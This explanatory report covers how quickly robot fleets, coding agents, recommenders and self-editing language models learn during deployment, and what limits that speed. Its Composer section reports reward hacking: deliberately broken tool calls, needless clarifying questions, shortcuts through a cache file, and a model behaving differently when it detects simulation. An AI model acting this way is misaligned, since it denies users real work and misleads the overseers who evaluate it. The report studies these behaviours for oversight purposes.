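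In tasks such as brewing tea, successes can be rare. If most attempts from some position fail and a few succeed, a critic that learns only the average outcome will rate that position very low. Wang and colleagues' critic instead learns the full distribution of outcomes and trains towards a value near the top of it, or a more cautious value where outcomes vary widely. This helped most in the long tasks, where the average score after practice was 0.91, compared with 0.78 for a critic that learned a single value.

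The online phase lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data. A policy trained only to imitate demonstrations averaged 0.76 over all eight tasks, and the final policy averaged 0.95. Reinforcement learning on the stored data had already raised the average to 0.88 before the fleet started practising, so the four hours account for 0.07 of the 0.19 improvement. On the long tasks, the score counts completed steps and gives half credit for a step that needed a second try, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91 per cent of the drinks turned out right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety during execution.

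*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a larger experiment in October, in which 96 AgiBot robots practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box, a task that takes two to three minutes. The robots made 9,834 attempts between 10:37 and 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch. The success rate rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, measured over 120 trials on two robots that were not used in the training. People operating the robots remotely succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts.

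The policy was first trained on demonstrations and human corrections, but people gave no further corrections during the run. Instead, it learned by imitating the fleet's successful attempts. When a robot failed, the computer took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the attempt ended, searched the successful attempts for the most similar moments, and made those moments appear more often in training. One robot's failure could therefore cause the policy for the whole fleet to be trained more on another robot's success.

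More practice did not always help. With only eight robots, and the same practice time for each, the policy got worse at phone packing and at assembling a stool. The researchers suggest that eight robots may not produce enough varied successes to match the failures. Updating the policy as often as the network allows may also give worse results than updating it less often. In tests with 16 robots, success was 86.7 per cent with a new policy every 500 training steps, but 75 per cent with one every 100 steps. The lower figure is slightly below the starting level, although over 120 trials so small a drop could be chance.

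Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the table and watched for danger. This was a lot of work because the fleet made 24 attempts a minute. A mark of "success" also carries very little information. It shows that the phone is in the box, but not that the arm passed close to somebody's face on the way.

A large fleet does help with correction in one way, because it can test updates quickly. The 120 trials take four to six hours of robot time, less than 1 per cent of the 660 robot-hours in the run. Shared among all 96 robots, they would take well under half an hour, even with time for resets. A company could therefore test many updates before the whole fleet used them. The test would still miss rare faults. A fault that never appears in 120 trials could still occur in as many as one attempt in 40, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

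### Learning on factory floors

The researchers ran the fleet experiments in set-ups they controlled. *Learning while Deploying* (2026), AgiBot's summary for general readers, presents robots in homes, stores and factories as the future source of such training data. AgiBot already has robots in factories, but there is much less evidence that they learn there.

AgiBot (2025) announced that it had deployed real-world reinforcement learning on a pilot production line with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, and called this the first such use in industry. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) more cautiously described it as AgiBot's own first use on an active line. Payne's *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics* (2025) reported the company's claim that its robots can learn new skills within tens of minutes. This is plausible,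 since CIDER achieved similar times on similar tasks. Ubergizmo (2025) repeated a claim of 100 per cent task completion over extended operation, but did not give the number of trials.

Ubergizmo also reported that the robots retrain only when the product or the surroundings change. If so, the robots learn online in short bursts. When the line switches to a new product model, the policy changes for tens of minutes and then stays fixed, which gives the factory an obvious time to test it.

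AgiBot has reported better figures from a production line. Eight of its robots worked on tablet inspection at Longcheer for six days in June 2026, loading and unloading test stations and sorting out defective units. According to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026), AgiBot counted 64,828 tasks with a success rate of 99.99 per cent, which implies only about six failures. Gasgoo noted that the public material doesn't fully explain how long the robots took to recover from a fault or how many engineers supported them. Gasgoo didn't mention any learning on the line, and the robots may have been running a fixed policy throughout, so the result is evidence of reliability but not of safe learning.

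The number of robots that could learn this way is growing. AgiBot built its 20,000th robot in September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026). If a tenth of those robots shared one learning policy, they would form a fleet about 20 times as large as the one that packed phones.

### Comparing the figures

| System | What changes | Data for the new task | Time | Success | Human help |
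|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5, one demonstration | Context window only | 3–12 seconds | Immediate | 59% average, ten tasks | One demonstration |
| GEN-1.5, one gradient step | Model weights | 1 minute | Not reported | 66.5%, a held-out task | Demonstrations |
| GEN-1.5, ten gradient steps | Model weights | 5 minutes | Not reported | 83% average | About 50 demonstrations |
| CIDER | Small policy network | 15 demonstrations, then practice | 10–20 minutes per task | 100%, six tasks | Demonstrations, corrections, resets, help with rewards |
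| RL tokens | Small actor and critic | 1–10 hours of demonstrations, then 15 minutes to 5 hours of practice | 2 hours for the Ethernet task | From 20% to 65% on the screw task | Demonstrations, corrections, success labels, handovers |
| Learning while Deploying, 16 robots | Part of the shared policy that generates movements | 652.5 stored hours, then about 60 robot-hours | 4 hours | Average score from 0.88 to 0.95 | Demonstrations, corrections, success labels |
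| Learning from Fleet Experience, 96 robots | Shared policy | Demonstrations and corrections, then 9,834 attempts | About 7 hours | From 79.2% to 98.3%, phone packing | Success labels, resets, safety watch |

Readers can't use the success rates to rank the methods, because each group chose its own tasks, robots and scoring. Developers ran most of these tests on their own systems, so an outside laboratory might get lower figures.

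These times exclude pretraining, which had gone on for more than eight months for GEN-1.5. Those months are part of what it takes to build such a robot, but they don't matter for the timing condition, because the developer finishes pretraining before the owner switches the robot on. After that, a bad demonstration in the owner's kitchen can take effect within seconds.

Human help matters more. In every experiment that lasted longer than a few minutes, people reset the scene, judged the results or took over when the robot went wrong. A robot left alone in a home would have none of this help and would probably learn useful skills more slowly. It would also have no supervisor to notice a dangerous habit as it formed. These experiments combined slow learning with close supervision, so they don't show how either would work without the other.

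Most of the tasks were also short, and all the success rates measure useful skills. None of these studies measured how quickly a robot learns harmful behaviour, which could well be faster because harm often needs no precision. For example, knocking a glass off a table takes far less skill than plugging in a network cable, which a robot may need two hours to learn.

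## How fast software systems learn from their users

Software can learn from far more experience than a robot fleet can. The 96 AgiBot robots made 9,834 attempts at packing a phone in a working day, while the code editor Cursor handles that many autocomplete requests in about two seconds. Cursor is the best-documented example of a product that trains on its users' reactions and sends them the updated model the same day. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and by November the editor had been renamed Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026). Cursor published its experiments on learning from users under the old name.

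### Cursor Tab: learning when to stay silent

Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day in 2025. Wrong suggestions distract programmers, and one solution is a separate filter. In 2022 GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had one that scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language, and blocked those scoring below 15 per cent. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to change the weights of the Tab model itself, so that it would make fewer bad suggestions.

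Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25 per cent, so a model that maximises reward will stay silent whenever it estimates a lower chance. Nobody has to program the threshold separately. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on jumps to other parts of the code.

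To improve the policy, the computer estimates the direction in which to move the weights:

direction = average of ( reward × gradient of log π(action | situation) )

Here π is the probability the model gives the action it took. The update makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. This estimate is only correct if the actions came from the version now in training. After each update the old data are out of date, so the company has to release the new version to see how people react to it. Releasing the new version and waiting for data account for Tab's cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

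Release is therefore part of the training method, and users are the first to encounter each new version. At 400 million requests a day, one cycle covers 25 to 33 million requests. A fault would reach many programmers before the next version could fix it, although a bad autocomplete suggestion usually distracts a programmer only for a moment.

Cursor's new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so Tab mainly learned to hold back suggestions that users would have rejected. One step of learning takes two hours, but a noticeable change in behaviour may need many steps, and Cursor doesn't report how many this one took.

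### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The second version started from an open model with about a trillion weights, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It did most of its learning before release, in simulated coding sessions.

Training on real sessions avoids two weaknesses of simulation. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a simulated computer can be very realistic, but the person using it is much harder to simulate. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can also sometimes detect that a session is simulated, and then behaves differently than it does with customers.

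The loop has five steps:

1. People work with the current checkpoint, and the editor records how they respond to what it does.
2. Cursor's servers turn billions of tokens (short pieces of text or code) from these sessions into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. The company runs the new checkpoint through its test suites. One of these is CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
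5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people who use the "Auto" setting, which chooses a model for them.

The whole process takes about five hours. Very little of that time is spent moving the new weights. Cursor's infrastructure supplier, Fireworks, sends only a compressed record of what changed, which usually reaches a distant data centre in under a minute. User feedback takes longer, but most of it arrives within an hour of an edit.

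The model learns less from each round than the amount of data would lead one to expect. In a simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and the computer can compare the results. A real user's request produces only one attempt, so the signal is noisy and each update needs a very large batch. Cassano also said that Cursor couldn't build a model from scratch this way, because people wouldn't use a bad model or give it feedback.

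Jackson and colleagues ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5, in which some users got the new version and others kept the old one. The new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3 per cent faster. These gains are modest, and Cursor does not report the number of users or the margins of error. Composer also learned two habits from the same loop that its engineers had to remove.

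### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Both habits were reward hacking, meaning earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The first involved tool calls, the structured requests Composer sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of the training data. Composer then learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward.

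This may happen because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one. When an honest attempt at a hard task fails, training makes that kind of attempt less likely, so other actions become more likely. Cursor discarded the broken calls, so training never made them less likely, and their probability could rise even though they earned no reward. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. The company does not say how its engineers noticed the broken calls.

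The second habit was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some of these questions are useful, because many requests are ambiguous. But the reward never made asking another question worse than making the edit, so the share of responses with an edit would have kept falling steeply. Jackson and colleagues say they found this habit by monitoring the edit rate. They changed the reward function to stabilise that rate, but don't give the new formula.

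Tab's reward similarly gives zero for staying silent. That was deliberate, because a programmer who gets no suggestion just keeps typing. The same kind of reward can work badly for Composer, because a programmer who asks it to fix a bug and gets only a question still has the bug.

Cursor doesn't report when either habit began, how long it lasted or how many people it affected, so nobody outside the company can work out the detection delay or the response time. At one release every five hours, a habit that took a week to find could have been present in as many as 33 versions. The damage was probably small, since a user who gets a broken call or an unnecessary question can try again. These cases show that engineers can correct learned behaviour after it reaches customers, but not that they can do so before it causes serious harm.

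Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk when training on real users, but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so if the reward captures what they want, a higher reward means a better model, and each hack acts as a bug report. This argument depends mostly on the reward capturing what users want. Users may well have been annoyed by the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding the examples that would have recorded their annoyance. Users also can't object to a fault they don't see, such as a security hole in code that otherwise works.

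Similar problems arise before a model is released to customers. During simulated training, Composer 2 began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments and tended to use the terminal instead of its other tools. Cursor added rewards to correct such behaviour. The next version found ways round some of its practice tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. When asked to rebuild a deleted feature, it found a leftover cache file and worked out the missing function's signature from it. The engineers discovered this with monitoring tools that use AI agents.

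### Matching drivers and ranking videos

Lyft's matching algorithm has learned online since 2021. It estimates drivers' likely future earnings, updates those estimates as rides take place, and uses them to choose which driver to send to each passenger. Lyft makes hundreds of millions of matches a year. According to Behdin and colleagues, the algorithm brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue annually, and passengers got their rides sooner.

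Lyft's estimates change continually, so it could not test each version before using it, the way Cursor does. Instead, it tested the learning algorithm as a whole with switchback experiments, in which a market alternates between the old algorithm and the new one. Splitting the passengers into two groups would not have worked as well, because both groups would have competed for the same drivers. The Lyft team still found that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". The experiments could show that the algorithm usually learned useful things, but not what it would learn during an event unlike any in the test.

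Recommendation systems were already updating faster. In *Monolith* (2022), Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, described a recommender that trained continuously on what people clicked and watched. The system represented each user and each item by a list of numbers, and every few minutes it copied the lists that had changed to the machines that served recommendations. It updated the rest of the network less often because those weights changed more slowly. A person's choices could therefore affect what they saw within minutes. ByteDance accepted a somewhat less reliable system in return for this speed.

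A recommender can also change the people it learns from. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps suggesting certain content until its users come to prefer it. The users' clicks then look like evidence that the recommendations were right, although the recommendations helped produce those clicks. A system that does this could easily pass an A/B test that measures clicks.

### Notes and skills that agents write

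An agent can learn from its users without a training run. Claude Code's notes to itself are one example. Some agents also use skill files, which contain written instructions, and sometimes small programs, for a particular kind of task. An agent that spends 40 minutes working out how to publish a company's website can write the steps that worked in a skill file and follow them the next time someone asks. Writing the file takes seconds, and the new behaviour starts when the software next loads it.

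Agents can also learn by saving notes to a file, which is much faster than Composer's five-hour loop, largely because it skips that loop's tests. Suppose a programmer with a deadline tells an agent not to run the slow tests that evening. If the agent records this as a general preference, it may skip those tests for weeks, and nobody at the company that made the agent would see the change. The effect is usually confined to one person or project. But teams often keep these files in a shared code repository, so a bad note can reach every colleague's agent as soon as they download the latest version. Agents that repeatedly revise their own instructions may also gradually lose safety behaviour.

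Keeping a new fact as text in the context window has an advantage over training it into the weights, because the model can reread the text, while teaching a model single facts through training is still hard. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports experiments that trained invented facts into Qwen3, a family of open models. After training on a bare statement of a fact, a model could recite it but was much worse at using it. Training on varied restatements narrowed the gap between reciting and using from 27.4 to 5.4 points. The study also tracked the facts through 20 to 100 later additions, because it was an open question whether a model can accumulate knowledge this way.

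### A model that edits its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, tried a different method, in which a model changes its weights by writing code. Earlier systems had models produce their own training data, but ordinary gradient steps still made the changes. Fan and colleagues blocked gradients altogether. They gave Qwen3.5 models access to their own weights and to their graded answers on practice mathematics problems. At each turn, a model could do one of three things:

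- run Python code that reads or changes the weights
- answer practice problems with and without the change, to compare the results
- read its own hidden states, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text.

A session allowed 20 runs of the model, each on a batch of problems or texts, and 200 runs of code. In the main experiment, a session lasted up to three hours, not counting a final check in which the researchers' software tested the proposed edit on 256 problems the model had not been able to use. The model then saw the result and chose whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

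The largest model, with 27 billion weights, went through eight such sessions. It submitted an edit in three and withdrew in five, three times because it had found no edit worth keeping and twice after the final check. The researchers tested the three submitted edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The unedited model got 57.2 per cent right, and the edited versions got 57.8, 61.3 and 63.8 per cent. The smallest gain could not be distinguished from chance. The best edit, which gained 6.6 points, added 0.5 to one type of setting in each of 48 layers.

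Most of the improvement seems to have come from finishing answers rather than from better mathematics. The unedited model often reached a result and then repeated itself until it hit the length limit, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. With the best edit, it hit the limit less often.

Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions, but every session started from the original weights, so later edits did not build on earlier ones. Each submitted edit replaced the one before, and the final check compared each edit only with the original model. If the sessions had happened in the opposite order, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8 to 57.8 per cent. Three different results have a one in six chance of appearing in rising order by luck.

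The final check also didn't reliably separate good edits from bad ones. It showed the same 2.5-point gain for the best edit and for the one that turned out to be nearly worthless. One reason may be that the check allowed shorter answers than the evaluation did. A company that let a model update itself every three hours would need a more accurate test to tell whether an improvement was real or due to chance.

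The smaller models did worse in an earlier version of the experiment, which left the decision entirely to the model:

| Weights | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | Most of its code failed, and it made no edit |
| 4 billion | It added random noise to its weights, solved nothing in its own tests, and withdrew the edits at the end |
| 9 billion | It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5 per cent to zero |
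| 27 billion | It withdrew its first edit, then submitted one in a second session that raised accuracy from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent |

The model with 9 billion weights had tested its edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show whether the edit broke anything it used to get right. In the largest model's first session, the model's last message contained the code to remove its edit, but the researchers' software did not run code in the last message, so the edit stayed in storage. Fan and colleagues still count the edit as withdrawn because the model wrote that it was withdrawing it. In a deployed system, the same error would leave a faulty version running after everyone thought it had been removed.

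The researchers also damaged a copy of the largest model by overwriting part of one layer with noise, which cut its accuracy to zero. The undamaged model located the fault and limited the extreme values without seeing the original ones. This brought accuracy back to 33 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent before the damage. Accuracy would have reached 55 per cent if the model had changed only the part it had correctly identified, but it also changed 19 others.

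Fan and colleagues argue that people can read, compare and reverse each edit because the model makes it with a short program. This makes the edits easier to undo than ordinary training, but their effects are still hard to predict. An engineer can see that an edit adds 0.5 to a setting in 48 layers without knowing how the model will now respond to a dangerous request. Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate every new version for safety and approve it before use. Their sessions used practice problems rather than customers' requests, so this was not yet online learning. But a company could run the same procedure on a deployed model's mistakes, and three hours is already shorter than Composer's loop.

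### General models at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, no leading AI laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights change while people use it. Grok 4.6, which came out in August 2026, followed the usual pattern of training before release. Cursor describes a long additional training run, then training on examples that Grok 4.5 had generated, and then reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. When a general chatbot seems to get to know someone, this is normally because its software saves text about them and loads it into later conversations.

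Composer did learn from its users through changes to its weights, but it is a specialised coding model, and it is unclear whether the five-hour loop is still running. Cursor attributes the improvements in Composer 2.5 to harder simulated tasks and new training methods, and does not mention real-time learning. The interval between updates may also get longer, because agents now work for hours without supervision and a company can't learn from a user's reaction until the user sees the result.

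Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions of Composer that would learn separately for individual organisations. This would limit how far a learned fault could spread. But each version would have fewer users, so a fault that people would notice within hours across all of Cursor's customers might go unnoticed for weeks in a company with 50 programmers.

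## Physical and computational limits on learning speed

Several limits slow learning, and engineers can relax some much more easily than others. Supervisors can rely on a limit in their planning only if next year's hardware or a better pretrained model won't remove it.

### Practice takes real time

If an attempt lasts 20 seconds, one robot arm can make at most 180 attempts an hour. A hundred arms can make 18,000, but the extra arms help only with work that can run in parallel. If each attempt depends on the result of the last, as when a robot adjusts its grip after every slip, a hundred arms still get only 180 rounds of adjustment an hour.

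Real rates are lower because robots don't practise continuously. In the phone-packing experiment in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, an attempt took two to three minutes, but each robot produced one labelled attempt about every four minutes. The other quarter to half of the time went on resetting the table, labelling the result and other pauses. Faults took up less time. One occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, and most were temporary, such as a lost network connection or a low battery. The software restarted only the affected robot, which kept the loss to 1.3 per cent of total robot time. If every fault had stopped all 96 robots for five minutes, the fleet would have lost about a fifth of its time.

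Failed attempts can also damage the robot. Suppose an arm damages its gripper once in 1,000 attempts. One arm would need a repair every five and a half hours of practice, and a hundred arms would need 18 repairs an hour. Developers therefore limit how risky a real robot's exploration can be, which also limits what it can discover.

The best way to ease this limit is to reduce the number of real attempts a robot needs. Behdin and colleagues cite a robot that learned to grasp objects from 5,000 real attempts, compared with 580,000 for an earlier system. The newer system did most of its practising in simulation. At 180 attempts an hour, one arm would need 28 hours to make 5,000 attempts and 134 days to make 580,000.

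### Simulated practice

The jar-opening policy of Xu and colleagues learned from 4,096 simulated robots at once. Even at normal speed, they could make about 737,000 20-second attempts in an hour, and none would wear out or break anything. A world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each movement, can replace a simulator written by hand.

The value of simulated practice depends on how accurate the simulation is. Behdin and colleagues note that friction, mass and inertia are hard to model precisely, that real robots wear with use, and that simulated cameras and delays differ from real ones. Small errors also accumulate in a world model. If it predicts each tenth of a second correctly 99 per cent of the time, its chance of predicting a full 20 seconds correctly is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. Software agents have an advantage because, according to Jackson and colleagues,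 realistic simulations are much easier to build for coding than for robotics.

Nguyen and colleagues also want to use simulators and world models to check each update before it reaches the robot. They warn that this check becomes less reliable as the robot's body changes and no longer matches the model. The check can also miss mistakes if developers use the same model for practice. For example, if a simulator makes wet glass less slippery than it really is, a robot can learn to hold glasses too loosely and still pass its test, because the test contains the same mistake.

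### Little information per attempt

A robot that learns only whether it succeeded gets very little information from each attempt. The unit of information is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If a robot succeeds with probability *p*, the label "success" or "failure" carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

A label recording success or failure carries the most information, one bit, when the chance of success is 50 per cent. When the phone-packing robots succeeded 79 per cent of the time, each label carried about 0.74 bits. When their success rate reached 98 per cent, each carried about 0.12. All 9,834 labels from that day contained at most 1.2 kilobytes of information, while the recording of a single attempt took up 1.58 gigabytes.

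The recordings show what the robot did and how the objects moved, but a failure label doesn't show when in a three-minute attempt something went wrong. Matching failures to similar moments in successful attempts partly made up for this. In a test with 16 robots, the policy reached 86.7 per cent with the matching and 64.2 per cent without it, which was lower than before the practice began.

A demonstration carries far more information than a success label, which gives at most one bit. Suppose a recording gives the positions of 14 joints ten times a second for ten seconds, with eight bits for each position, or 11,200 bits in total. Most of these bits are redundant because arms move smoothly, but if only 1 per cent were useful, the demonstration would carry as much information as at least 112 success labels. An arm making 180 attempts an hour would need about 37 minutes to collect that many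 labels.

The number of examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, called its sample complexity, depends heavily on the feedback it gets. Suppose a lid opens at only one of 64 gripping forces. A robot that learns only whether the lid opened will need about 32 attempts on average. If a person also says whether the grip was too weak or too strong, the robot can halve the range each time, and six answers are enough. If a person demonstrates the right force, one example is enough. Now suppose the robot must also find the right one of 64 twisting speeds. With only the lid to go by, it needs about 2,000 attempts on average. Answers about each setting reduce that to 12, and a single demonstration is still enough.

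Luck also affects real outcomes, so a robot needs roughly 80 attempts with each of two grips to tell one that works 80 per cent of the time from one that works 60 per cent of the time. If the second grip works 70 per cent of the time, the robot needs about 290 attempts with each. When a robot learns by asking people questions, developers can design it to get more from each answer. Nguyen and colleagues describe robots that ask people which of two movements they prefer. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so the robot chooses the pair whose answer will be most informative.

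### Waiting for the outcome

A system can't learn from an outcome that hasn't happened yet. In a week of nonstop practice, a robot could complete 30,240 rounds of a 20-second task or 2,520 rounds of a four-minute one. A coding agent whose users take an hour to react could complete 168. A system that recommends exercises for a bad back gets only four rounds a year if it takes three months to find out whether they worked. Running more copies of a system provides more data in each round but doesn't make the rounds shorter.

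Longer tasks also make the feedback harder to use. Wang and colleagues' tea-making robots received a reward only at the end of the task, and the critic had to trace it back through several minutes of movement. For software agents, Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

Developers can shorten the wait for feedback by rewarding something that happens sooner. Cursor measures whether an edit stays in the code, which it can see long before anyone knows whether the finished software is secure. Training then runs faster, but it optimizes for edits that stay in the code rather than for secure software. At one update every five hours, Composer could go through more than 400 versions before there was any evidence of a problem that takes three months to appear.

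Updating less often is only a partial solution, because the system keeps collecting data with an outdated policy. In the test with 16 phone-packing robots, the success rate was 86.7 per cent when the robots received a new policy every 500 training steps and 80 per cent when they received one every 1,500.

### Computation

The number of arithmetic operations in one gradient step is roughly

6 × number of weights × number of tokens

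For each token, running the network takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more. In a robot model, the tokens include pieces of camera images as well as text. If a model has 3 billion weights and each training step uses 256 examples of 1,000 tokens, a step takes 6 × 3 billion × 256,000, or about 4.6 quadrillion operations.

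In July 2026, an executive at the chipmaker NVIDIA called its Jetson T5000 the most powerful computer module for humanoid robots (郑, 2026, *英伟达发布多款物理AI产品，两款机器人计算模组明年上市*). The next two modules in the series, due in early 2027, are smaller and slower. NVIDIA's data sheet (2026) lists up to 2,070 trillion operations a second for the T5000, but only with 4-bit numbers and networks that contain many zeros. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, for which the specifications in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) imply about 258 trillion operations a second.

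The table compares the T5000 with eight H100s, which are common data-centre chips, and with a current data-centre rack whose specifications come from NVIDIA. Training is assumed to reach 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Hardware | Peak 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | Memory | One step | 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson T5000, on the robot | 258 | 128 GB | 45 seconds | 10 days |
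| Eight H100 chips | 7,900 | 640 GB | 1.5 seconds | 8 hours |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, 72 chips | 288,000 | 20,700 GB | 0.04 seconds | 13 minutes |

A measured training run closely matches the middle row. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) reports 20,000 steps of 256 examples in 8 hours on eight H100s. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because models differ in size and in tokens per example. The figure for the rack is optimistic, because 72 chips splitting such a small job would spend much of their time exchanging data.

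A robot therefore could not do conventional training during its working day. It could do ten training steps, which would take about seven and a half minutes. In eight hours on its charger, it could do about 640.

### Memory, power and heat

Training needs much more memory than running a model. A model with 3 billion weights takes about 6 gigabytes to run, at two bytes per weight. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight to hold the weight, its gradient and several running averages, or 48 gigabytes in total, plus space for intermediate results. The T5000 could hold this, but not the 160 gigabytes that a model with 10 billion weights would need. Its memory also transfers only 273 gigabytes a second, so reading and rewriting the 48 gigabytes takes about a third of a second, however small the batch.

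Training only a small add-on module saves memory, but it can still need a lot. *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) used this method to adapt OpenVLA-OFT, a robot model with about 7 billion weights. The training used 63 gigabytes of memory, even with only eight examples per batch.

Power limits continuous learning more than brief learning. The T5000 draws at most 130 watts, so one 45-second step uses about 1.6 watt-hours and ten use 16, less than 1 per cent of a 2-kilowatt-hour battery. Training without a break would empty that battery in about 15 hours, even if the robot never moved. All of that power turns into heat inside the robot's body, and the chip slows down when it reaches 109 °C. Running the same step in a data centre wouldn't save much energy, since it would use about 2 watt-hours, based on the 40,000 newer chips that NVIDIA fits into a 100-megawatt site.

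A robot's computer also has to control its body. According to Maheshwari, the T5000 can divide its processor into isolated parts, so one part could learn while another keeps the robot balanced, but each would get only a share of the speed. Most robot models currently run on larger machines. In the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), every model whose hardware is given runs on desktop or data-centre processors, and robot computers run only the smaller part of a divided system.

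### Moving the data

If the learning takes place elsewhere, the robot has to send data from its experience there. The 96 phone-packing robots shared a link of 30 gigabits a second. Together they made 24 attempts a minute, each producing 1.58 gigabytes of data, so they used about 5 gigabits a second, or a sixth of the link's capacity. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take more than ten minutes to send one attempt, so a robot that made one every four minutes would fall further behind with each attempt.

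Compression largely solves this problem. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, stored 4,000 demonstrations from four cameras in 35 gigabytes, or less than 9 megabytes per demonstration. The same home connection could send one in under four seconds. Downloading all the new weights for a 3-billion-weight model (6 gigabytes) takes eight minutes at 100 megabits a second, and an add-on module takes much less time. Practice is therefore more likely than data transfer to be the slow part of a home robot's learning loop.

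### Stability

Faster hardware doesn't let a system take gradient steps of any size. Each step follows the slope of the error at the current weights, and that slope changes as the weights move. Take a single weight *w* whose best value is zero, with an error of ½*hw*², where *h* measures how sharply the error curves. A step of size η changes the weight to

(1 − η*h*) *w*

If the curvature *h* is 1 and the step size η is 0.5, each step halves the distance to the best value. If η is 2.5 and the best value is 0, a weight that starts at 1 goes to −1.5 and then to 2.25, so every step makes the error worse. The error shrinks only if η is below 2/*h*. In a network, the direction in which the error curves most sharply sets this limit for all the others.

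Noise also limits the step size. With a small batch, the calculated slope reflects the quirks of a few examples, and a large step makes the system learn those quirks. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many. Generalist AI found this trade-off in GEN-1.5, where learning from a single step worked better with a larger batch and a larger step.

A third problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. Zhu and colleagues measured this on real robots by training a model on five one-armed tasks, such as stacking and hanging objects, one after another. They scored each task from 0 to 100. At the end, the model averaged 31.4, with 20 on the first task and 0 on the second, while models trained separately for each task averaged 86.9. Mixing recordings of the earlier tasks into the training raised the average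 to 97.2.

Keeping 2 per cent of the recordings from earlier tasks was enough to prevent forgetting on average, but the robot had to rehearse them often. When only one training batch in 20 came from earlier tasks, scores on those tasks fell by about 21 points. Developers can therefore relax this limit, but the robot learns more slowly because rehearsing old skills teaches it nothing new.

Nguyen and colleagues also recommend deliberately limiting how far each update can move the robot's state. A harmful change should then be small enough to detect and reverse. This works only if the measure of distance reflects changes in the robot's behaviour. GEN-1.5 learned whole new tasks while its weights changed by less than 0.15 per cent, so a 1 per cent limit on weight changes would have allowed all of those updates.

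### What pretraining changes

GEN-1.5 seems to avoid most of these limits because it can learn from a single demonstration or a few gradient steps. Generalist AI concludes that adapting a model takes negligible resources after enough pretraining, and compares one-step learning to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

This could work because selecting a behaviour the model already knows takes little information. If pretraining has given a model a million behaviours, picking out one takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, which a single demonstration can easily supply. A network that starts from nothing needs vastly more data, because it also has to learn how to recognise a jar, where to put the robot's fingers and what to do when the lid slips. The limits still applied to GEN-1.5, but Generalist AI had supplied most of the necessary data during pretraining.

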